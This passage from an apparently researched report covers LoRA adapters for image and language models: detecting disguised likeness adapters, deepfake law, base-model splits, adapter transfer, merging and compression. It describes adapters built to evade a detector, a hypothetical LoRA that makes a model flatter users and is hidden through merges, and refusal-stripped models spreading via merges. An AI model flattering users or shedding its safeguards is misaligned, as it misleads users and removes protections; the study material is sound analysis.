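Here v₁·z measures how far the input points along v₁. Suppose σ₁ is 3, σ₂ is 1, and there are no other directions. An input of length 1 that points exactly along v₁ gives 9, one along v₂ gives 1, and one at right angles to both gives 0, so the adapter ignores it. If an adapter has learned a person, the words that call up that person should point along the strongest directions. SCOPE uses this as follows:

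1. Find the two strongest directions in each adapted layer that reads the prompt directly.
2. Score words and common two-word phrases by how closely they match those directions. The search also joins word fragments, because a name like "chunli" (a video-game character) may not be a single unit in the model's vocabulary.
3. Combine high-scoring words and phrases into prompts of up to nine items and improve them with an evolutionary search, still without generating a picture.
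4. Generate five pictures for each prompt on the resulting shortlist with the adapter and five without it, from the same starting noise.
5. Discard prompts whose adapter pictures vary more than the base model's. From the rest, choose the one whose pictures best match those from the other prompts and differ most from the base model's.

Leaving picture generation until step 4 saves most of the computing, since scoring a prompt is much cheaper than drawing it.

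The researchers collected 48 public adapters and trained 116 of their own, depicting 19 public figures and 10 invented people. They used between 19 and 46 web photographs for each public figure, which supports the claim that about 20 are enough. They used an image-recognition model to score SCOPE's pictures against reference pictures. Zero is the best score, and they counted anything up to 0.3 as a match.

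On adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with readable trigger words, SCOPE averaged 0.114. The best rival that also started with no hints averaged 0.383, and a method that was given pictures of the target averaged 0.183. The team then used SCOPE's results to judge whether each adapter depicted its true subject and whether it depicted one wrong subject. These judgments were correct 98% of the time.

The test behind that 98% was easy because it offered only one wrong answer and the triggers usually contained the subject's name. An uploader who wanted to hide something could use a meaningless string instead. The researchers trained matching pairs of adapters that differed only in whether the trigger was a name or a meaningless string.

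| Adapter depicts | Base model | Readable trigger | Meaningless trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Real people | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| Invented people | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| Invented people | Stable Diffusion XL | 0.212 | 0.358 |

On average, SCOPE still detected the real people, though less clearly. But for invented people on Stable Diffusion XL, the average did not meet the cut-off. The researchers also trained adapters to spread their effect over many directions so that no direction stood out. About 86% of these still produced their subject with the right trigger, and SCOPE missed only 4% of that group. This test covered one attack, by a trainer who did not know SCOPE's exact settings.

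Two limits matter more for a site like Civitai. Qiu and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. Flux has a different architecture, and 44% of the December 2024 Flux LoRAs that the Oxford team examined on Civitai were likenesses. The second limit is that SCOPE produces a prompt and pictures but no name, so a reviewer would recognise a film star but couldn't tell a private person's face from an invented one. The method can therefore catch a disguised model of a celebrity, but it doesn't solve the problem Maiberg raised about people nobody recognises. It could at least show a reviewer that a file called "Test model" draws the same woman every time, which is a reason to ask the uploader who she is.

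### What the laws cover

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and it gave them until May 2026 to set up a procedure for doing so. Because both provisions concern images, the Act would apply to an intimate sample image on an adapter's page but, on a plain reading, not to the adapter itself. Civitai's ban was much broader, covering images of fully clothed real people and the files used to make them.

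The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to mark the output as artificial, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are deepfakes. An uploader could satisfy such rules and still distribute a model of someone who never agreed to it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires sites to handle complaints about illegal content, but this helps the person depicted only if another law makes the adapter illegal.

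In Britain, the Online Safety Act prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes but not making them, and in early 2025 the government said it intended to criminalise making them too. Transformer noted in July 2025 that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing the tools. The Act has had one large, indirect effect on adapters. Civitai blocked visitors from the UK on 25 July 2025, according to a list of sites affected by the Act that Wagner and Cetinic cite. The block also cut off their access to landscape and drawing-style adapters.

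British and EU lawmakers have since turned their attention to "nudify" tools, which convert a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Whether a ban covers adapters depends on how it defines a tool. One of Civitai's 30 most-downloaded adapters was a "nudifying" LoRA, which is a component of such a tool. A ban limited to finished apps or services would not cover it, but one that defined tools by a file's purpose probably would.

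A likeness adapter is harder to fit under such a definition. Its maker may have described it as a portrait tool, and the sexual content may come entirely from another file. A law covering every file that could contribute to a fake nude would include both files, along with the detail enhancers people use for any kind of picture.

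## How image communities split over base models

Users of image models have changed base models several times since 2022, and each change has left behind many adapters that don't fit the new model. These adapters stay online but lose their users. Deleting an adapter has almost the reverse effect, because it removes the file from a hub but not the copies people have already saved.

### Wrong shapes and moved weights

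An adapter file stores its small matrices under the names of the layers they change. In a model with a different architecture, the names or shapes don't match. For example, the layers that read the prompt receive 768 numbers for each word or word fragment in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 2,048 in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). A rank-16 adapter for one of the 1.5 layers has an A matrix with 16 rows and 768 columns, which can't be multiplied by a list of 2,048 numbers. Some programs stop with an error, while others skip whatever doesn't match and generate the image as if no adapter were loaded.

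A *base-model fork* is a heavily retrained version of a base model that gathers its own adapters and users. Retraining changes the values of the weights but not the shapes of the weight matrices, so an adapter made for the original model loads normally. But it may work poorly on the fork, because its maker trained it to correct the original weights.

A layer with two inputs and one output can show the effect. Suppose its weights are W = (2, 1), the trigger word reaches it as the input (1, 3), and the pictures come out right when its output is 10. The base alone gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, so training finds an adapter that adds the other 5, such as BA = (0.5, 1.5), which gives 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5. The table shows what the same adapter does after someone retrains the base.

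| Model | Input for the trigger word | Output without adapter | Adapter adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | (1, 3) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Fork in which this layer's weights became (3, 2) | (1, 3) | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Fork in which only earlier layers changed | (3, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the fork changes this layer's own weights, the adapter still adds 5, but the layer already gives 9, so the total is 14 instead of 10. Lowering the adapter's strength to 0.2 brings the total back to 10 for this word, though probably not for others. If the fork changes the earlier layers, this layer receives a different pair of numbers for the same word, and the adapter adds 0.5 × 3 − 1.5 × 1 = 0. Adjusting the strength can't fix this, because any multiple of zero is zero.

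A real fork mixes both effects across hundreds of layers, so an old adapter's effect may be too strong, too weak or slightly wrong. Language models have the same problem. In *ReLoRA* (2026), an adapter made for Llama 3.1 8B performed worse on every further-trained version of that model than on the original.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the filter in version 2

Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022. It ran on ordinary gaming graphics cards, and its licence allowed commercial use except for a list of forbidden purposes. A month later Stability AI released version 2.0, and many users refused to switch.

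Add-ons for 1.5 did not work on the new version. According to the release notes, mirrored on GitLink, its image network had as many weights as 1.5's but was trained from scratch and used a different text encoder. That encoder produced 1,024 numbers per word fragment instead of 768, so adapters for the layers that take in the prompt didn't fit. Other layers had the same shapes as before, but their weights were unrelated to the old ones.

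The complaints were mostly about what the model could no longer draw. To remove adult content, Stability AI had filtered the training pictures with a classifier that scores how likely each one is to be unsafe. A Stability AI model card gives the cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative, so even a picture that scores 0.15, and is probably harmless, is removed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Pictures of buildings, landscapes and wildlife had improved, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

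Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, defended the filter. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that he told users the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images, because allowing both was a recipe for disaster. According to The Decoder, he also denied that the company had deliberately restricted artists' names, whose loss had caused a separate protest. His argument about children is serious, since a model that can draw both things can combine them. It justifies removing pornography, but not a cut-off that also removed many clothed adults. Two weeks later, the company loosened the filter for version 2.1.

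Hobbyists began training LoRAs for Stable Diffusion in large numbers around the turn of the year, when most of them were still using 1.5, so the first big collection of image adapters was built for the older model. That helps explain why at least 22 of Civitai's 30 most-downloaded adapters were still for 1.5 in January 2025. Because so few people had moved to version 2, the old files stayed in use and version 2 never built up a comparable collection.

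### SDXL, Pony and Illustrious

SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, gave people a better reason to move. It made pictures with four times as many pixels as 1.5, and its image network was about three times as large. It also needed more graphics memory, which gave people with small cards a reason to stay with 1.5. None of the 1.5 adapters worked with SDXL, so makers who moved had to train theirs again, and for a while two communities worked side by side.

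Switching to a new base model was also getting harder. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) mapped about 63,000 Hugging Face models and their recorded parents. Adapters made up around half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their share grew with each later generation up to Flux. Unlike a checkpoint, an adapter is useless without its base. The map covers only documented models, and fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models have a recorded parent.

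SDXL was weak at explicit images and many cartoon characters. Pony Diffusion V6 XL, a fork from January 2024, filled both gaps. Its maker retrained SDXL on roughly 2.6 million images, many of them explicit, with captions that included detailed tags. Users switched mainly for its content and because it followed those tags closely. Pony kept SDXL's architecture, so older SDXL adapters loaded, but faces and styles often came out wrong. Civitai gave Pony a separate category from SDXL.

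A gap in a popular fork can create demand for a particular adapter. The maker of Pony Diffusion removed artists' names from the training captions, so the fork could not imitate a named artist on request. "Not Artists Styles for Pony Diffusion", an adapter that supplies drawing styles, became one of the most-downloaded files on Civitai.

The Korean company OnomaAI released Illustrious XL in September 2024. It is also based on SDXL, but OnomaAI trained it on Danbooru pictures and kept the names of characters and artists in the captions. Users could produce many of those characters and artists' styles by typing a name, without an adapter, which gave them a strong reason to switch. A Pony adapter for a popular anime character might work on Illustrious with mixed results, but users often no longer needed it.

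The licences differed too. Pony's terms barred paid image services from running it without permission, which its maker gave to Civitai and Hugging Face. This hardly mattered to people generating images at home, but other paid services couldn't offer the fork unless they also got permission, so their customers couldn't use the adapters made for it there.

### Flux and the bases of 2026

Licence terms could also keep a model from being adopted. Stability AI's next release, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, came out in June 2024. It generated mangled human bodies and had unclear commercial terms, and Civitai refused models based on it until it could settle what the terms meant. In August, Black Forest Labs, founded by researchers who had worked on the original Stable Diffusion, released Flux.1, which drew hands and lettering well and followed prompts written as ordinary sentences.

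Flux.1 had much greater hardware needs. Its 12 billion weights take up 24 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than most home graphics cards hold, so many people ran compressed versions. Most people trained adapters on an open version limited to non-commercial use, though a second, faster open version had no such limit. Flux.1 also used a transformer in place of the older image network, so no Stable Diffusion adapter could load on it.

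The closest thing to a ranking of base models is a count in the UK AI Security Institute's *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (July 2026), based on 63,288 image adapters from one large, unnamed platform. Among the adapters whose base the researchers could identify, 68.7% were for Flux models, 18.5% for SDXL and its forks, and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 together had 2.0%, which fits their poor reception.

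These counts cover uploads and don't show what people still load. They also group Pony and Illustrious with SDXL and combine different Flux generations. Nearly half of the files came from a single training program, so its developers' choices could have shifted the totals. The split on a site for anime artists would probably look quite different.

No single base has clearly replaced them in late 2026. The newer releases compete on size as well as quality:

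- Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model with 5.6 billion weights, less than half as many as Flux.1, and included a version meant for fine-tuning. In the company's own tests it beat larger open models.
- Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion. It makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer card from 2020, according to Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026) reports that commercial use needs a separate licence.
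- Anima, from CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org, has only 2 billion and specialises in anime. BizyAir's *Anima-Base-v1.0* (2026) describes training on several million anime pictures and warns that the model is poor at realism.

Older bases remain in use alongside these. According to Releasebot, one of the two engines in Civitai's current training tool still supports Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Pony, Illustrious, the related NoobAI, Flux.1 and Anima. Users must accept the licence for MiniMax H3 Image, a newer base, before they can train on it.

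Two models with the same brand name can't necessarily use the same adapters. Flux.1 has 12 billion weights and FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion, so they cannot have all the same matrices, and an adapter for the first does not simply carry over to the second. Adapter makers who want to support several base models usually train again for each one. For a comparison in fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs*, the maker used one striped drawing style and trained a separate adapter for each of eight bases, including Krea 2, Z-Image and two sizes of Klein. Each run used five pictures and 100 steps.

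### Which adapters people combined on one service

Upload counts don't measure how people use adapters together. The best record of that is a public dataset from Alibaba's commercial image service, covering 15 November to 8 December 2024. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this dataset, which includes a file listing the adapters loaded for 68,195 image jobs. Users loaded no adapter in 77.7% of the jobs, one in 20.7%, and several in 1.6% (1,090 jobs).

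Zhang and colleagues call the base model that an adapter appears with most often its dominant base model. In 90.6% of the 1,090 jobs, all the adapters shared a dominant base. Each job runs on only one base, which means that in most jobs people didn't borrow an adapter normally used with a different one. Among fairly common adapters, 66.2% of the pairs that appeared together at least three times shared a dominant base, compared with 25.1% expected if people had paired adapters at random.

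Of the 874 adapters in the file, 89.8% appeared on at most two base models, and only five appeared on 18 or more. This is partly because many adapters were rarely used. Half appeared five times or fewer, and an adapter used once can appear on only one base model.

The term "base model" is also broader here than in the history of Stable Diffusion. No adapter fits 18 different architectures, so the dataset must count forks and other checkpoints of the same architecture as separate base models. The five widely used adapters show that some traits do cross between related checkpoints. Alibaba replaced all the names with codes, so what these adapters draw is unknown, but they seem most likely to be all-purpose files such as detail enhancers.

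Jobs with adapters also took longer. Those without any averaged 23.6 seconds, compared with 39.2 seconds for one adapter, 40.4 for two, 44.7 for three and 40.8 for four. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 15.6-second increase with the first adapter to loading it and merging its weights, but loading took only about 4.4 seconds. The jobs may also have differed in other ways, since those with four adapters were faster on average than those with three. For example, people who use adapters may also ask for larger pictures or more steps.

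The study covers one company for less than a month. The file that lists the adapters has no dates, and Zhang and colleagues could not match it to the file that has them. They could see which bases gained and lost users (about half of the ten most popular changed within 12 hours) but couldn't check whether use of a base's adapters fell as the base lost users.

### Carrying an adapter to another base

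Researchers have tried to convert old adapters so that people don't have to train new ones. An early attempt, *X-Adapter* (Ran, Cun and colleagues, 2023), loads the adapter into Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model it was made for, and runs that model alongside SDXL. Extra layers translate the old model's internal numbers into a form SDXL can use and add them to SDXL's own. Ran and colleagues trained these layers once, on 300,000 pictures with no adapter loaded, so the same layers work with any adapter made for 1.5. For each picture, the old model runs alone for the first fifth of the steps, and then both models run together.

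Ran and colleagues tested X-Adapter on two style LoRAs from Civitai, with five people rating the results from 1 to 5. It scored 4.38 for image quality, compared with 2.93 for the same LoRAs on 1.5. For keeping the style, it scored 4.14, compared with 3.45 for a simpler method in which SDXL repaints a picture made by 1.5. Five raters and two styles are limited evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may not preserve the identity of a particular person or object, which is the purpose of a likeness adapter. It is also slow, taking 16.1 seconds per picture in a later comparison, against 3.7 for an ordinary SDXL adapter on the same type of data-centre card.

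Later methods change the adapter itself. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, project it onto the new layer's weights:

(BA)new = U Uᵀ (BA) V Vᵀ

The columns of U are directions in which the new layer's weights can change its output, and the columns of V are input directions that those weights respond to. The multiplication keeps only the part of the adapter's change that lies along these directions. If the two layers differ in size, the method first fits a linear map that brings the old layer's directions as close as possible to the new layer's.

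LoRA-X aims to lose as little as possible in transfer, so it requires makers to train a special adapter that only strengthens or weakens directions the old base already uses. It therefore doesn't help transfer adapters already on the hubs. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also estimated how hard transfer would be between pairs of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were below 0.5 within the 1.5 and SDXL families, but higher between the two families.

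*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces the same team's next method, ProLoRA, which accepts ordinary LoRAs. ProLoRA keeps the part that LoRA-X would drop and maps it onto the directions that the new layer's weights leave unused. The team moved adapters from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from it, and compared the results with copying the adapter weights unchanged into the most similar layers.

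| Adapter on SSD-1B | Resemblance to the subject (higher is better) | Distance from the right style (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.352 | 0.239 |
| Copied from SDXL | 0.475 | 0.166 |
| Converted with ProLoRA | 0.501 | 0.025 |
| Trained on SSD-1B | 0.539 | 0 by definition |

For a particular dog, cat or toy, copying an adapter recovered about two-thirds of what a new one would have added, and ProLoRA recovered four-fifths. For an origami style, copying recovered only 30% and ProLoRA about 90%. Converting an adapter with ProLoRA took four and a half minutes and didn't require the original training pictures. The team also converted adapters for two photorealistic forks with good results, but did not test Pony or Illustrious, whose makers retrained SDXL for very different subjects.

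Results were much worse when the new model had been sped up. *DART* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested adapters for Wan 2.2, which makes videos in 40 steps, on a version retrained to need only four. It scored how much of each adapter's effect remained, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 none. The six adapters averaged −0.46 when attached unchanged, meaning they tended to push the videos away from the intended effect. The new conversion method raised this to 0.13. Simply turning the unchanged adapters down to three-quarters strength gave 0.12, although the videos were of lower quality.

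Conversion therefore works best between closely related base models, where people need it least because the old adapter may already partly work. If the maker still has the training pictures, retraining is usually better. If the pictures are lost, the maker can generate new ones with the old base model and adapter and train on those, but the new adapter will also copy the old one's faults.

### What a split stops, and what a fork spreads

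A split slows the spread of traits. Flux users can't use a style that exists only as a Pony adapter until someone remakes it for Flux. How much this matters depends on how easy the training images are to get. Anyone can find photographs of a famous actress, so makers can reproduce her likeness on each new base model. But a style that one person trained on private drawings may fall out of use along with its base model if that person has lost interest, even though the file is still on the hub.

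Adapters trained on a popular fork also spread the fork itself, because everyone who uses them has to run it. When someone uses a Pony adapter for a car, any people in the picture are still drawn in Pony's style. Each new adapter trained on the fork gives users another reason to load it.

Training on a specialised fork also ties the adapter to that fork, because the adapter leaves out whatever the fork already supplies. In the small example, the fork with weights (3, 2) already gave 9, so an adapter trained there would need to add only 1 to reach 10. On the original base, which gives 5, the same adapter would bring the total to only 6. An adapter meant for many forks is better trained on their common ancestor, though the result on each fork will be somewhat weaker.

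The Alibaba data suggest that traits in base models reach more pictures than traits in adapters. The most popular base model handled 30.7% of requests, while the most popular adapter appeared in about 2% of jobs, and more than three-quarters of jobs used no adapter. At those rates, a trait built into the leading base model would have reached about fifteen times as many pictures as one in the leading adapter. The comparison is rough because the two shares come from different files, and the models are identified only by codes, so what they drew is unknown. People who worry about what adapters carry should probably look first at the few checkpoints underneath them. In Wagner and Cetinic's test with the prompts "woman" and "man", for example, the most-downloaded checkpoints drew mostly nude women.

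## Why language-model users share merged models and image users share LoRAs

Language-model users depend on complete checkpoints even more than image users do. The usual account is that image users share LoRAs and load them as needed, while language-model users merge adapters into models and share the results. Two maps of Hugging Face, which link models to their recorded parents, support only part of this account.

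### How far the contrast holds

Horwitz and colleagues found that merging was about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models, which include both image generators and programs that analyse images. Compressed copies were common among language models but made up less than 0.15% of vision models. Language models also had longer family lines. In a count of 314,000 models, more than 96% of the vision models were one step from the root of their family, compared with 55% of the language models. More than 5% of the language models were at least five steps away.

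Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected records of 1.86 million models. They counted 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and their figures imply that about 21% of the fine-tuned models had a parent that was itself a fine-tune. They describe merges as considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative, so the ratio of 35 compares a small share with a very small one.

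Horwitz and colleagues found that people who build on Llama 3 overwhelmingly make adapters, just as people who build on Flux do. This fits poorly with the usual account that language-model users share merged models while image users share LoRAs. Language-model users also upload plenty of adapters, so any difference must lie in what other people then do with them.

Both maps rely on what uploaders record, and most models have no parent listed. The "merge" label also leaves out many merged models, because Hugging Face applies it to combinations of several models, while people who merge a single LoRA into its base model usually label the result a fine-tune.

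Upload counts are also a poor measure of use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, started with all 2.67 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026. They excluded the newest ones and those under 300 megabytes, which probably removed most adapters. Only 7% of the remaining 967,000 had at least two likes, so most complete models attract as little interest as most adapters.

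Downloads are a better measure. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, annotators examined each week's 200 most-downloaded models from June 2020 to August 2025, which account for about half of all downloads. The table shows the share of those downloads that went to each of three kinds of model, which can overlap.

| Kind of model | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
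| Adapters and similar small fine-tunes | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merges | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Merges' share was shrinking while compressed models grew elevenfold. The adapter figure combines image and language models, so it doesn't show how many people download language adapters. But the table suggests that, contrary to the usual account, language-model users mostly share complete, compressed models, only some of which are merges.

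### From an adapter to a single file

A trait that starts in a LoRA can reach a home computer in four steps, though many models skip one or more of them:

1. Someone trains the LoRA and folds it into its base, which gives a checkpoint.
2. Someone else averages that checkpoint with other models from the same base.
3. A third person compresses the result.
4. The same person uploads it as one file, which other people download and run.

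Averaging weakens whatever the parents do not share. If two models with the same base W have changes D₁ and D₂, their average is:

½(W + D₁) + ½(W + D₂) = W + ½D₁ + ½D₂

If D₁ consists of a folded adapter, the merged model has that adapter at half strength, as if a user had set λ to 0.5. Averaging the result with another model that lacks the adapter reduces it to a quarter, and a third such round reduces it to an eighth. But if both parents contain the adapter, it stays at full strength. An adapter in a popular parent can persist through many rounds of merging because people keep combining that parent's descendants with one another.

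*Quantization* compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. A model with 24 billion weights takes up 48 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At half a byte per weight, it takes up about 12 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. A common method divides the weights into small groups, gives each group a step size, and stores each weight as a whole number of steps.

Suppose weights are rounded to multiples of 0.02 and a merged adapter adds 0.004 to each of two weights. The first goes from 0.093 to 0.097, and both values round to 0.10, so the adapter's effect on it disappears. The second goes from 0.048 to 0.052, so its rounded value changes from 0.04 to 0.06. Over many weights, about one in five moves up by a full step and the average change is still 0.004, which is why the trait usually survives. But someone who subtracts the original base model will find rounding errors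 of up to 0.01 on every weight, more than twice the size of the adapter's own change. A pattern across the whole matrix may still be detectable.

The last step usually produces a GGUF file, which contains the compressed weights and the vocabulary and settings needed to run them. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can download and run this file with a command or a click.

### A family of 147 models

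Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's model, five were fine-tunes and 13 were compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own, and one had far more descendants than the other. That branch divided again, and the family covered five generations by the time the researchers collected their data.

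None of the 13 compressed copies led to anything further, which is typical. Among more than 400,000 recorded relationships, Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of compressed models had no derivatives, because people who want to train or merge prefer the full weights. People therefore mostly run different files from the ones they build on. A full model's download count misses much of its influence. Half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined.

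The Granite family contains no merges, but they are common in other families. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied 143 models from the family of Qwen 2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 7 billion weights, and 81 were merges.

Long lines of descent are still unusual. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) reports that most families in a set of 109,211 models stopped within two generations of fine-tuning. Laufer and colleagues, however, found a few models almost 40 generations from their root.

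### Single-file software and compression

The best-supported explanation for the popularity of complete models is that home software makes them easy to run. The main evidence comes from 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of language models altered to stop refusing requests. It found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. Of the projects' introductory pages, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program for running models at home, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

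The number of new projects began to rise quickly in mid-2025, as Ollama's catalogue matured, but the number of altered models did not rise quickly until that November. A larger supply of altered models therefore can't have started the rise in new projects, although growing interest in AI generally could have contributed to it.

Other counts show how much of the traffic goes to people who repackage models. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, files from lmstudio-community, which prepares models for LM Studio, had 16.4% of downloads, more than any other developer's. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from summer 2026 that ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth mainly publishes compressed versions of other people's models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. According to baeke.info (2026), the number of GGUF repositories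 grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for Hugging Face's standard format.

Image users also rely on repackaged models, however. The makers of ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, had 5.4% of downloads in the ranking that also lists lmstudio-community. ComfyUI's users still load adapters on top of those models, because the program treats a LoRA as an ordinary part of a workflow. Ollama can also load a separate adapter, but complete models are easier to use there because its catalogue offers them ready to run, while the user has to find an adapter that fits the exact base model.

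Compression alone explains little of the difference. Flux has 12 billion weights and the popular Llama has 8 billion, but Horwitz and colleagues found many compressed copies of Llama and few of Flux. Image users who run a compressed Flux can still add a LoRA to it. Compression matters more in combination with software that runs a model from a single file. If a maker trains an adapter on uncompressed weights and then loads it onto a compressed base, the base weights differ slightly from those used in training. A maker who merges the adapter into the base before compressing gets one file, which can be tested exactly as users will run it.

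### Rankings of whole models

Merging may also have been an easy way to climb Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored uploaded language models on a fixed set of tests. Averaging two models needs no training data and little computing, so one person can try dozens of merges and submit the best.

Tamura and colleagues collected 2,934 models from the leaderboard, and 827 of them (28%) were merges, a far higher share than among downloads. Part of the gap may come from how they selected models, since they wanted ones with some record of their parents, and merging software usually writes that record automatically.

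The leaderboard may explain why people made merges, but not why anyone would run them. The version that Tamura and colleagues used appeared in 2024, the year merges fell to 1.4% of downloads. Horwitz and colleagues did find that merged language models had 30% more influence, measured by their descendants' downloads, than other models with the same parents. They point out that this doesn't show that merging caused the difference. People may choose better models to merge. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025, so comparing the number of new merges before and after would be a better test of its effect.

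### Loading, checking and mixing

The extra time that adapters take is a weak explanation for the difference. Image users load adapters even though jobs on Alibaba's service took about 16 seconds longer with one adapter than with none. The slowdown is smaller for language models, because a rank-16 adapter adds only about 1% to the number of multiplications. Switching adapters in the middle of a conversation takes longer, because the model's stored results for the earlier text depend on the old adapter, so the program normally has to process the whole conversation again. But someone who uses the same adapter all day avoids this delay.

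The effort of checking adapters matters more. The LoraHub studies found that strangers' language adapters add little when software combines them. Many also do not fit the user's base model. When Aharon and colleagues extended their audit to more groups of adapters, 0% to 15% of the adapters passed, depending on the group. In each group, 43% to 96% of the adapters that loaded were for a different base model.

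Someone who publishes a complete model has already matched the adapter to its base model for everyone who downloads it, while someone who publishes only an adapter leaves each user to do the matching. Image users face the same problem, but they can often see within a minute that a face is wrong, then lower the adapter's strength or try another file. A language model with a mismatched adapter may still write fluently while its answers get worse.

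Image users might also prefer LoRAs because they want a different adapter for each picture. Someone may want a watercolour style for one picture and a film star's face for the next, and it would make no sense to store a 24-gigabyte copy of Flux for each. Someone who uses a language model for email, homework and code generally wants one model that does all of these at any time. Image users might also want to combine adapters in one picture, for example to show two characters in a particular style, but there is less evidence for this. Roughly 93% of the jobs with adapters on Alibaba's service used only one, though hobbyists on Civitai may combine more.

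### What merging does to the record

Suppose somebody trains a LoRA that makes a model flatter its users, merges it into Llama 3.1 and uploads the result as a fine-tune. Somebody else averages that model with three others, and a third person compresses the averaged model. The compressed model's page lists the averaged model as its parent, and the averaged model's page lists the four models that went into it. None of these pages needs to mention the LoRA. A user who notices the flattery has four possible sources to investigate, and each may have several parents of its own.

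Merges often have better records of their parent models than other derivatives do, since the merging software lists the parents. Information about what the parents contain is more easily lost. Laufer and colleagues found that, on average, a parent's documentation page was about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of the derivatives' pages contained wording that suggests a program wrote them.

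About 15% of derivatives also had a different licence from their parent. Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass its terms on with any derivative and forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, but some uploaders may just have accepted a default without reading the original terms.

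Parent models can also disappear. Of the 33,870 in the records that Horwitz and colleagues used, 1,612 were no longer on the site. One was the original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was still listed as the parent of 3,038 models.

Even when a model is carefully documented, people tracing its origins have a lot to reconstruct. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces 409 upstream models, datasets and other components, up to eight steps back, for Olmo 3 Instruct, an unusually open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A hobbyist's merge might involve as many, with hardly any of them written down.

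A model's weights contain some evidence of which model it was derived from. Horwitz and colleagues developed a method that measures the distance between models by comparing the weights of 100 neurons from each. It processes the models in order of upload, because more than 99% of recorded parents appeared before their derivatives, and looks for each model's parent among the earlier models with the closest weights. It assumes that no models were derived from compressed copies. In three families with known histories, it identified between 79% and 85% of the links, compared with between 19% and 51% for an earlier method.

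Merges are harder to trace. Suppose the base is the point (0, 0) and two fine-tuned models are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each changed a different part of the weights by the same amount. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from both parents and from the base. By distance alone, the merge could just as well be a third fine-tune of the base. Horwitz and colleagues therefore take a merge's parents from its page whenever the page lists them.

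Knowing a model's parents helps predict some traits but not others. Tamura and colleagues estimated each model's test results by averaging those of its recorded relatives. Within the Qwen family, the estimates' correlation with the real scores was 0.61 for reasoning about long stories, 0.43 for graduate-level science questions and only 0.18 for following instructions. The test included just 18 models, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that fine-tuning and merging change how a model responds to instructions more than what it knows.

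### Models altered to stop refusing

Most companies train their language models to refuse some harmful requests, and many people publish versions without these refusals. Because the alteration is a change to the weights, it spreads in the same way as any other trait. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and sorted 12,360 repositories into four kinds:

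| Kind of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 66% |
| Original altered models | 3,471 | 28% |
| Merges | 547 | 4% |
| Datasets for altering models | 178 | 1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 did the sorting, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so individual figures may be off. The figures also count repositories, several of which may contain the same weights. Even so, compressed copies outnumber merges by about 15 to one. Most copies inherit the alteration from the original. Merges matter because they can pass the alteration to a model whose other parents still refuse harmful requests, and merging can weaken safeguards even when only one parent lacks them.

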